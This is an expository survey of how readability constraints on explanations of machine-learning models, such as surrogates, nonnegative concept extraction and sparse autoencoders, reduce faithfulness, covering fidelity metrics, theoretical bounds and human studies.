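# Readability constraints on explanations of AI models and their cost in faithfulness

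## What an explanation format is and how its losses are measured

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes for a person how the model turns inputs into outputs. Many models compute with millions or billions of numbers, too many for anyone to read, so people who build explanations first restrict the form an explanation may take. They may allow only a handful of factors, only parts that add up and never cancel, or only effects that run in one direction. Some replace measured quantities with a few categories such as "low" and "high". An explanation format is the set of forms that such rules allow. A narrow format makes an explanation easier to read but often less accurate about the model, and researchers have several ways to measure this loss of accuracy.

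### Models, activations, attributions and surrogates

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a label, "grant" or "refuse". A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples.

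A neural network computes its output in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits a network at one layer into two successive functions, one from the input to the activations and one from the activations to the output. An explanation can describe how outputs depend on inputs, or it can describe the activations. Explanations of activations often present them as a mixture of a few concept vectors, which are directions in the activations that people take to stand for something they can name, such as a rabbit's ear.

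An attribution is a list of scores showing how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. For a refused loan, the scores might be −0.7 for debts, +0.2 for income and 0 for age. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that some methods allow negative scores and others don't, and that a list of scores does not itself make a prediction. To get a prediction from the list, researchers often keep the high-scoring features, reset the others to a baseline value and run the model on the altered input.

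A surrogate is a simpler model whose predictions imitate the original's. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes the usual method, which is to pick some inputs, record the model's outputs on them, and fit a small decision tree or a linear formula $g$ to those pairs. A good surrogate also reproduces the model's mistakes, so if the lender's model rejects every applicant born in March, the surrogate does too.

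### Faithfulness, intelligibility and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

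They also invent a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights parts of a text as the reasons for a model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Better decisions by users are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

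Intelligibility is how well people can read an explanation and use it to predict or judge the model, and only a task can measure it. In forward simulation, for example, people see an input and its explanation and guess the model's answer without access to the model. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it. A two-line rule is easy to apply, but even someone who applies it correctly will guess wrong wherever the rule and the model give different answers.

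### Where the constraint sits

The same restriction can be applied at three places, and it affects faithfulness differently at each. As an example, suppose someone wants an explanation with only one factor for the toy model $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+2x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data.

The developer could restrict the model itself by training a one-factor model in place of $f$. The model then serves as its own explanation, which Subhash and colleagues write as $E(f)=f$. Any loss is in the model's performance on its task. Small decision trees are the standard example of such models, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked like any other.

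An analyst could instead leave $f$ unchanged and fit a one-factor surrogate to it. The best fit, $g=5x_1$, reproduces every output in the data exactly because the fitting procedure attributes the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. But $f$ depends on $x_2$, so $g$ misrepresents the model and will fail on any input where the two factors differ.

The restriction can also apply only to what is displayed. For an input with $x_1=x_2=1$, the analyst computes attributions of 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, then shows only the larger. The displayed value is correct but leaves out two fifths of the total. Because the analyst does not refit the explanation, nothing compensates for the omission or disguises it. The missing 2 is the remainder, which is the part of the computation that the explanation does not reproduce. The analyst could print it next to the 3.

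### Four fidelity scores

A fidelity score estimates faithfulness. Most such scores compare only results, without checking how they were produced. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to an assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. The surrogate $5x_1$ shows how the assumption can fail, because it scores perfectly on the data even though it reaches its predictions differently from the model it explains.

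For a model that gives labels, the simplest score is the share of inputs on which surrogate and model agree:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model outputs "refuse" for 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always outputs "refuse" scores 0.95. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore report separate rates for the inputs that the model labels positive and those it labels negative.

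Where the explanation rebuilds a table of numbers $X$, such as activations with one row per input, researchers often report the relative error of the reconstruction $\hat X$:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\lVert X-\hat X\rVert}{\lVert X\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect reconstruction has a relative error of 0, and an all-zero reconstruction has an error of 1. Because of the square root, a relative error of 0.5 means that the squared size of the error is a quarter of the squared size of the original.

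Variance explained measures the same kind of gap against a different standard, the error that one would make by always answering with the average. In *Aligned Training* (2026) the formula is

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\sum_k\lVert x_k-\hat x_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert x_k-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The same formula works for surrogates of models that output a number, with $f(x_k)$ in the place of $x_k$ and $g(x_k)$ in the place of $\hat x_k$. Definitions under this name differ, however. *Llama Scope* (2024) divides by $\lVert x\rVert^2$ without subtracting the mean, which makes the score one minus the squared relative error. The choice can matter a great deal. Take a single activation that averages 10 and typically strays from that by 1. An explanation that always answers "10" explains none of the variance by the first formula and 99% by the second.

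The remaining score applies to language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. To find out whether the rebuilt activations preserve what the language model needs, researchers put them in place of the originals and let the model carry on from there. They then look at its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, with $p$ the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure as three runs over the same text: one with the model untouched, one with the activations at a chosen layer set to zero, and one with the reconstruction in their place. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combine the three losses as

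$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the untouched model, $H_0$ for the zeroed activations and $H^{*}$ for the reconstruction. Suppose the losses are 3, 13 and 3.5. The score is then $(3.5-13)/(3-13)=0.95$.

That 0.95 depends heavily on how badly a model does with a layer set to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) built an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses average activations as the baseline where others use zeros. If that baseline had a loss of 8 in the example above, the same reconstruction would score 0.9.

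An explanation can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. *FACE* (2025) reports image classifiers whose top label stayed the same after a reconstruction while the full set of probabilities shifted. Nor does a high score show that people can understand the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly without people learning anything from it.

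### Narrower formats, old data and new data

Take two formats, $A$ and $B$, with every explanation in $A$ also in $B$. Then

$$\min_{g\in A}\text{error}(g)\;\ge\;\min_{g\in B}\text{error}(g)$$

because whatever explanation is best in $A$ is also available in $B$. The fastest runner in a school cannot be faster than the fastest runner in the district. Adding a constraint shrinks the set, so the best fit gets worse or stays the same.

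Fel and colleagues' measurements follow this order. They used three methods to rebuild the last-layer activations of image classifiers from a small number of concept vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) in effect limits only the number of vectors. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) also forbids negative values, both in the vectors and in the amounts of each. K-means assigns each image to exactly one vector. On the network ResNet50, the average relative error over ten image classes was 0.54 for PCA, slightly higher for NMF at 0.57, and higher still for k-means at 0.66. The ranking was the same on the other two networks they tried.

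The inequality holds for the error that the fitting procedure minimizes, on the data used for fitting, if the procedure finds the minimum. Many procedures don't, so a constrained fit can have lower error than an unconstrained one simply because its search went better.

A simpler explanation can match a model better on new data because it is less prone to overfitting. Suppose an analyst explains a model with 100 input features by fitting a linear surrogate to 50 sampled points. There are more coefficients than points, so in general infinitely many surrogates fit the sample exactly, and most of them are wrong elsewhere. If the model's output near those points depends on only three features, a surrogate limited to three coefficients is much less likely to overfit. It may fit the 50 points less closely but match the model better on new ones. A fidelity score is therefore more informative when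 it is measured on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate.

Fel and colleagues extracted concept vectors from different subsets of the images and measured how much the vectors changed. On ResNet50 the instability was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means, the reverse of the ranking by error. This measures how stable the vectors are rather than the error on new images, but the mechanism is probably similar, since a tighter format leaves less freedom to fit chance features of a sample.

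A constraint helps more when data are scarce and when it is roughly true of the model. An analyst who can run the model can often fix scarcity by labeling more inputs. With enough labeled inputs, the constraint's advantage on new data fades, and a constraint that is false of the model lowers accuracy on new data as well as on the data used to fit the explanation.

### Rao's theorem

Beyond these comparisons between formats, Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that no simple explanation can match a complicated model everywhere.

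Rao measures the simplicity of a function $f$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$ on every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Rao counts a function $g$ as interpretable if $K(g)\le k$, where the limit $k$ represents how much a person can take in. Rao proves that, for a fixed constant $c$, if $K(g)<K(f)-c$, then $g(x)\ne f(x)$ for at least one input $x$.

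To prove this by contradiction, suppose $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$. That would make $K(f)$ no larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

Rao's theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest exact description of a model $f$, any shorter description must be inexact. The theorem gives only a weak lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the smallest possible distance between two different outputs of the model. For a yes-or-no model, this guarantees only one disagreement among all possible inputs. For a model that outputs a real number, the distance can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error.

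An explanation simpler than the model can have zero average error over the inputs in use, although Rao also argues that this error must be above zero. For example, a classifier might follow a one-line rule on every photograph anyone will ever take, but behave in a very complicated way on random static. The rule is far simpler than the model and has no error on photographs.

For some functions the necessary error is large. Rao considers a yes-or-no function on strings of $n$ bits whose $2^n$ answers are set by coin flips, and states that every explanation shorter than almost $2^n$ bits must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That threshold is too high, because a program that stores 60% of the answers and outputs "no" for the rest is short enough to qualify but errs on only about 20% of inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the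 full table, so those must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Trained networks differ from these random functions because they have learned some regularity, which is why they work on new data.

A short program isn't necessarily readable, since a few lines of code can scramble their input so thoroughly that no reader could guess the output. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort it takes to understand, but acknowledge that in practice formulas for complexity measure size. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) treats shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

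The model's complexity, $K(f)$, can be tiny even when the network is big. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network with 20,486 weights that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, had written the weights directly, and only 815 of them were nonzero. Two AI models then independently translated the network into Python code, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. The code tracks which way the ball is moving, predicts the column where it will land and moves the paddle there. This network therefore has a readable explanation with no measured error. Rao's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the network isn't complicated in Rao's sense.

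That network began as a plan that someone could write down, but most networks do not. Goworek and colleagues contrast it with a network trained on the same game in the ordinary way, which uses nearly all its weights. They also asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it. The network reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained one. Some trained networks do have short descriptions. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs of 22 to 31 lines, some with zero error, from small trained networks of a special design, on tasks such as adding the last two numbers in a sequence. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about how the layers behave, a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) has an exactly equivalent program. The guaranteed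 size of that program grows exponentially with the network's size, so the program needs simplifying before anyone can use it.

Suzuki and Wang try to tie the loss to the difficulty of the task. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

$$\underbrace{-\log Q(y\mid x)}_{\text{poor performance}}+\underbrace{\text{length of the explanation}}_{\text{in bits}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{C(y\mid x)}_{\text{complexity of the task}}$$

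Here $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right output $y$, and $C(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. If the task is complex and the model performs well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. This result goes further than Rao's because it starts from what the model has to do. The bound is informative mainly when outputs are long, as with text and images. A yes-or-no answer always has a very short program, so for a classifier the right-hand side never exceeds a small constant, and the bound doesn't meaningfully limit how short the explanation can be. The result also covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work the question that matters most in practice, which is how much a partly faithful explanation must lose.

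### Covering fewer inputs

An explanation may be right about some inputs even if it cannot be right about all of them. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the range of inputs that a surrogate is meant to describe its coverage, and study the trade-offs between coverage, complexity and fidelity. In an opening example, a decision tree with seven leaves agrees with a complicated model on 92% of points across the whole input space. A much simpler surrogate can do as well in a small enough region, because a curved boundary is nearly straight at that scale.

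The experiments use points drawn at random, usually 2,000 of them, inside a sphere of varying radius around the input being explained. One test uses a neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with a linear classifier as the surrogate. As the sphere shrinks, the surrogate's agreement with the network rises and then levels off. On a second dataset, of circles, the surrogates are decision trees with no depth limit, and they get simpler as the sphere shrinks. On medical data about diabetes, the surrogates are fitted with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero. Smaller spheres again tend to give higher accuracy, and the surrogates begin to use fewer factors.

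Rao proves that the best local surrogate's worst-case error is never larger than the best global surrogate's, because a surrogate's largest error over part of the inputs cannot exceed its largest error over all of them. Average agreement can still be lower locally, since a small region that straddles the model's decision boundary may contain most of the hard cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues accordingly report the advantage of local surrogates only as a general trend.

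A surrogate fitted to a smaller region explains the model's behavior on fewer inputs. In the crescent experiment, the coefficient of one feature is positive for the largest sphere and negative for the smaller ones. Each surrogate summarizes only its own region, so a reader who applies the sign from the largest sphere to a smaller one will get the direction of the effect wrong. If the region is small enough, a perfect fit is easy to achieve but nearly useless. Between two surrogates of equal simplicity and fidelity, Poyiadzi and colleagues would choose the one with more coverage.

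### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg made an informal version of Rao's argument five years earlier. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means the two will differ on some inputs. Researchers had routinely judged one another's methods "not faithful" by constructing a case where the method failed. If nearly every method must fail such a test, the test doesn't help in choosing between them. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and therefore ask for faithfulness to be measured on a scale.

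They suggest two ways to grade how faithful an explanation method is. Researchers could grade it by model and task, since the same method might be good enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also grade it by input, and say for which inputs, or for which single decision, the explanation is trustworthy. The second kind of grade is the useful one for the judge in their example, because a method that is right about 95% of defendants may still be wrong about the one in court.

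The Breakout program and any model simple enough to read directly are exceptions to the premise. They barely weaken the case for a scale, because a scale can include a perfect score. A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as faithful enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition as a challenge to the field.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer one way to measure the degree. If two inputs get the same explanation, they reason, the model should give them the same label. Writing $e(x)$ for the explanation of $x$, they define the consistency of an explanation as

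$$m(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

where $x'$ is a random input of the kind that occurs in use. Say a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". If the model gives the label "savannah" to nine in ten of the pictures with that explanation, the consistency is 0.9. The figure depends on which pictures come in. Dasgupta and colleagues mention an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be reasonable in North America and would not be in Australia. Anyone who moves the system from one place to the other has to measure its faithfulness again.

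## Nonnegative explanations, whose parts can only add

Suppose an explanation describes one activation of an image classifier as 50 units from one part and −48 from another. The total of 2 is correct, but a reader who sees only the larger part will overestimate the activation by a factor of 25. Nonnegativity requires that no part and no amount of a part be below zero, so parts can only add and cannot cancel each other.

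Write the explanation's total as a sum of parts $v_j$ in amounts $u_j$:

$$\hat x=u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_kv_k$$

If all these numbers are nonnegative, every entry of $\hat x$ is at least as large as the same entry of each $u_jv_j$. Whatever one part contributes is still there in the total, so a reader can study the parts one at a time. With signed parts, one part may describe something that the others remove completely. Most people also find it hard to picture a negative amount of something, such as minus two rabbit's ears in a photograph.

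### PCA, k-means and NMF in one formula

Fel and colleagues write their three methods for finding concept vectors as one problem with different constraints. They record $p$ activations for each of $n$ images of the same class, which gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows. Each method then looks for $k$ concept vectors, the columns of $V$, and a table $U$ with the amount of each concept in each image:

$$\min_{U,V}\lVert A-UV^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{cases}V^{\mathsf T}V=I & \text{(PCA)}\\ \text{each row of }U\text{ has a single 1 and otherwise 0s} & \text{(k-means)}\\ U\ge 0,\;V\ge 0 & \text{(NMF)}\end{cases}$$

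PCA requires the concept vectors to have length one and be perpendicular to each other. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because for any $k$ vectors there is a perpendicular set that produces the same combinations. K-means sorts the images into groups, and each concept vector is the average of its group.

The activations in these experiments come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the k-means group averages nonnegative, so every k-means solution also satisfies NMF's conditions. NMF's lowest possible error must therefore lie between those of PCA and k-means. The measured errors follow this order on ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 (0.60 for PCA, 0.63 for NMF and 0.72 for k-means) and MobileNetV2 (0.73, 0.75 and 0.84).

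Squaring the ResNet50 errors of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.66 shows roughly where the loss comes from. PCA leaves about 29% of the activations' squared size unexplained, NMF 32% and k-means 44%. Most of NMF's error therefore comes from using so few concept vectors, and nonnegativity adds about three percentage points.

### Four photographs

Nonnegativity can also raise the number of parts that an exact description needs. Take four photographs and record whether each shows day, an indoor scene, an outdoor scene and night, in that order:

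$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{matrix}\text{indoors by day}\\\text{outdoors by day}\\\text{indoors by night}\\\text{outdoors by night}\end{matrix}$$

Rows 1 and 4 add up to $(1,1,1,1)$, and so do rows 2 and 3. Row 4 therefore equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1, so the table has rank 3 and three signed parts are enough to build all of it. But it is odd to describe the last photograph as a daytime outdoor scene plus a nighttime interior minus a daytime interior.

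If the parts must be nonnegative, the table needs four parts. It has entries equal to 1 at positions (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4), with the row given first. A single part that contributed to both (1,1) and (2,3) would have to be present in photographs 1 and 2 and include both "day" and "outdoors". It would then also add something at (1,3), making the first photograph partly an outdoor scene. The table has a zero there, and no other part can subtract the excess. Any other two of the four positions lead to the same contradiction, so each position needs its own part. Four parts are enough, for instance day, night, indoors and outdoors.

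An analyst who uses only three nonnegative parts has to accept some error. If the first three photographs are the parts, the closest description of the fourth is half of the second plus half of the third. This gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a scene that is equally day and night, indoors and outdoors. The relative error for the table is about 0.35.

However, signed parts can be readable too. Each of the four photographs is exactly the average photograph, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, plus or minus a day–night direction, $(\tfrac12,0,0,-\tfrac12)$, and plus or minus an indoor–outdoor direction, $(0,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$. Many readers would find these two axes simpler than four separate properties. But PCA won't necessarily find these axes. Both account for the same amount of variance, so rotated versions fit equally well, such as a direction that runs from "indoors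 by day" to "outdoors by night".

### Stability and realistic reconstructions

This ambiguity may be one reason PCA's concept vectors were much less stable than NMF's across subsets of the images, on all three networks. Fel and colleagues also point out that if every picture of a dog shows its head, the head contributes nothing to the variance, so PCA may overlook it.

NMF also produced more realistic activations than PCA. A ReLU never outputs negative values, but a PCA reconstruction of its activations can contain them. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, and their response is poor evidence of how the network normally behaves. Fel and colleagues scored how far each reconstructed activation lay from the nearest real one. On ResNet50, the score was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and k-means. The gap between PCA and NMF was wider on EfficientNetV2 (2.44 and 1.98)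 and almost nothing on MobileNetV2 (0.16 and 0.15).

Rebuilt activations can each be close to the real ones and still misrepresent them as a group. K-means, for example, replaces thousands of different images with a few averages. A second score therefore compares the distribution of rebuilt activations with the real distribution. On this score, NMF has no consistent advantage over PCA. It did better on EfficientNetV2 (0.38 against 0.47, where lower is better), worse on ResNet50 (0.21 against 0.17) and the same on MobileNetV2.

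### Can people recognize the concepts?

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested whether people could understand the concept vectors. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with five example images. They had to pick the concept that matched the region, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also gave each concept a name of one or two words and rated their confidence and satisfaction.

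The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of the three methods and three scenarios. Two scenarios used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, one with the network ResNet50 and the other with Inception-V3. The third used ResNet50 on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. In all, 157 people completed the survey, and the researchers excluded those who scored below 20%.

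| Scenario | Measure | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Correct matches | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| | Confidence | 77.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Correct matches | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| | Confidence | 69.3% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | Correct matches | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |
| | Confidence | 79.5% | 75.0% | 61.1% |

People matched NMF concepts more accurately than PCA concepts in every scenario ($p<0.001$ for each). On ImageNet with ResNet50, the PCA group was right about half as often as the NMF group but equally confident. With Inception-V3, the NMF group was the most accurate and the least confident, although chance could easily explain the differences in confidence ($p=0.30$). The PCA group was clearly less confident than the NMF group only on the bird photographs ($p=0.002$), where, oddly, people matched PCA concepts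 best.

The advantage over k-means is less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of the three scenarios, the one with Inception-V3 ($p=0.019$). Participants agreed more on the names they typed for NMF and k-means concepts than on those for PCA concepts, but the difference was significant only for birds.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for PCA's poor results. On a plot with "mouth" on one axis and "eyes" on the other, only positive values mean anything. PCA measures its directions from the center of the data, so one of them may point toward negative values and correspond to nothing recognizable. K-means finds meaningful directions but may use two groups for the same concept, one where it is faint and one where it is strong. NMF can represent both strengths with one vector. They did not test this explanation separately.

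The way they displayed the concepts may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. They illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, so participants saw examples of only one of the two ends of a PCA direction.

Zhang and colleagues also measured fidelity by rebuilding the activations using between 5 and 50 concept vectors and comparing the network's predictions before and after. PCA reproduced the predictions best and k-means worst. NMF came close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of vectors grew. Even the best reconstruction sometimes changes a prediction, so they suggest that the approximate model could be deployed instead of the original for some uses.

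### Signed weights and agreement with predictions

Nonnegative concepts do not guarantee that an explanation of the network's decision is free of cancellation. In networks such as ResNet50, the last activations pass through an averaging step and a single linear layer. Zhang and colleagues' equation for the score of a class can then be put as

$$\text{score}=\sum_j s_jw_j+r+b$$

where $s_j$ is the average amount of concept $j$ in the image, $w_j$ is the weight that the network gives to that concept for this class, $r$ is the contribution of the remainder and $b$ is a constant. NMF keeps every $s_j$ at or above zero, but the weights come from the network and can be negative. A cat's ear may count against "dog". The parts of the activation only add, while their effects on the score can still cancel.

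The equation also shows how a small remainder can cause a large error. The network multiplies the remainder by its own weights to get $r$, so a slight inaccuracy in a heavily weighted direction can change the prediction. NMF finds concepts without using those weights. *FACE* reports that after a reconstruction by CRAFT, an earlier NMF method, ResNet-34 recognized only 40% of the train photographs it had originally classified correctly.

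The remedy in *FACE* is to add a term to NMF's objective for agreement with the model's predictions:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;V\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-UV^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UV^{\mathsf T})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations into class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to reconstruction.

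With 25 concepts on ImageNet, the divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220, compared with 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for Zhang and colleagues' method. The improvement was much larger for MobileNetV2, at 0.221 compared with 0.400 and 0.469. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.22 means the differences in probability add up to at most 0.66, out of a possible 2, which is a fairly loose guarantee.

Although *FACE* achieved better agreement, its squared reconstruction error was higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' method on every combination of network and dataset, and higher than CRAFT's on two of the six. Its lower divergence is also expected, since the method minimizes divergence. A more independent test removes the concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's accuracy falls, with higher scores for faster falls. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, *FACE* scored 0.891,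 CRAFT 0.752 and Zhang and colleagues' method 0.484.

The extra term changes which concepts people see. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head highest, while *FACE* ranks the fur on the body highest. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlights hair and *FACE* highlights facial features. *FACE* presents its concepts as the network's real reasons. The deletion scores partly support that claim, but agreement between predictions alone doesn't establish it.

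On ImageNet, setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 or more sharply reduced faithfulness scores and the network's accuracy on the rebuilt activations. *FACE* includes no study with human readers, so it is unknown whether its concepts are as easy to recognize as those of ordinary NMF.

### Where nonnegativity enters a sparse autoencoder

An SAE rebuilds a list of activations $x$ as $Dz+b$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $z$ holds the amount of each feature, and $b$ is a constant list. Most SAEs don't allow negative amounts. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that this restriction is separate from sparsity, the requirement that only a few features be active.

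They begin with the problem that an SAE tries to solve for each $x$:

$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert x-(Dz+b)\rVert^2+\lambda R(z)$$

The penalty $R$ discourages the use of many features. A standard way to solve such problems, the proximal gradient method, alternates between two operations. It moves $z$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, and then replaces the result $u$ with

$$\arg\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert z-u\rVert^2+\lambda R(z)$$

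which is the best compromise between staying near $u$ and keeping the penalty low. Starting from $z=0$ with a step of size one, the first move gives $u=D^{\mathsf T}(x-b)$. An SAE makes only this one step, with trainable weights in place of the fixed ones in $u$.

The choice of $R$ then determines how the SAE turns $u$ into amounts. JumpReLU forbids negative amounts and adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each nonzero one. Setting a positive entry $u_i$ to zero instead adds $\tfrac12u_i^2$, so keeping it gives a lower loss when $u_i$ is above the threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The table compares the rules for $u=(3,-4,2,0.5)$, with $\lambda=1$ and at most $k=2$ active features.

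| Rule | Penalty or limit | Negative amounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sum of the amounts | forbidden | $(2,0,1,0)$ |
| JumpReLU | number of nonzero amounts | forbidden | $(3,0,2,0)$ |
| TopK | at most $k$ nonzero amounts | forbidden | $(3,0,2,0)$ |
| AbsTopK | at most $k$ nonzero amounts | allowed | $(3,-4,0,0)$ |

The first three rules discard the −4, although it is the largest entry in absolute value. Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, allows negative amounts and keeps the $k$ entries farthest from zero.

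### Why a two-ended concept takes two features

Suppose a language model represents grammatical gender along one direction $d$, with "man" at $+d$ and "woman" at $-d$. A feature with direction $d$ and a nonnegative amount can produce only "man", so the SAE needs another feature, with direction $-d$, for "woman". Zhu and colleagues show a single AbsTopK feature that covers both, with positive amounts for "man" and negative amounts for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

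Opposed pairs occur in practice. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that are active unusually often in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma. Most of them, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, had a partner that pointed in nearly the opposite direction, so each pair used two features to represent one line.

A single quantity can produce such a pair, so we can't infer from the pair that the model has two opposite concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives how the best nonnegative SAE represents a single quantity when the penalty is the sum of the amounts. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the constant $b$ that gives the lowest penalty is the median, because the median minimizes the total distance to the data. Features then have to represent the values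 on either side of the median.

If the values are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, the median is 0 and no value is below it, so one feature is enough. If they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the SAE needs one feature for values above 3 and another for values below. Dorrell proves that two features are always enough and that the split appears when the quantity exceeds its minimum in more than half of the data. Sentence length, which has no opposite, could therefore appear as a "long" feature and a "short" feature. Such pairs result from the spread of the data and the SAE's restriction to nonnegative amounts, and Dorrell notes that they disappear when negative amounts are allowed.

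### What happens without the constraint

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on four small language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity and usually preserved the models' predictions better. Some improvement was to be expected, because AbsTopK's signed dictionary of $H$ directions is equivalent to a nonnegative dictionary of $2H$ directions in opposed pairs. A comparison at equal $H$ therefore favors AbsTopK.

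Zhu and colleagues' evidence on interpretability comes from tests of what one can do with the features, such as detecting a concept, removing knowledge about a topic or changing one attribute without affecting others. In their table of scores across models and layers, AbsTopK was best in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. These results are more mixed than their claim that AbsTopK outperformed both alternatives across the whole set of tasks.

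It won every time on two kinds of test. One checks whether removing selected features takes away an unwanted association, and the other checks whether removing them affects only the intended concept. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) left out both kinds because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on their reliability. None of the tests involves a person reading a feature. Zhu and colleagues also left out automated scoring of the features' descriptions because they considered it unreliable.

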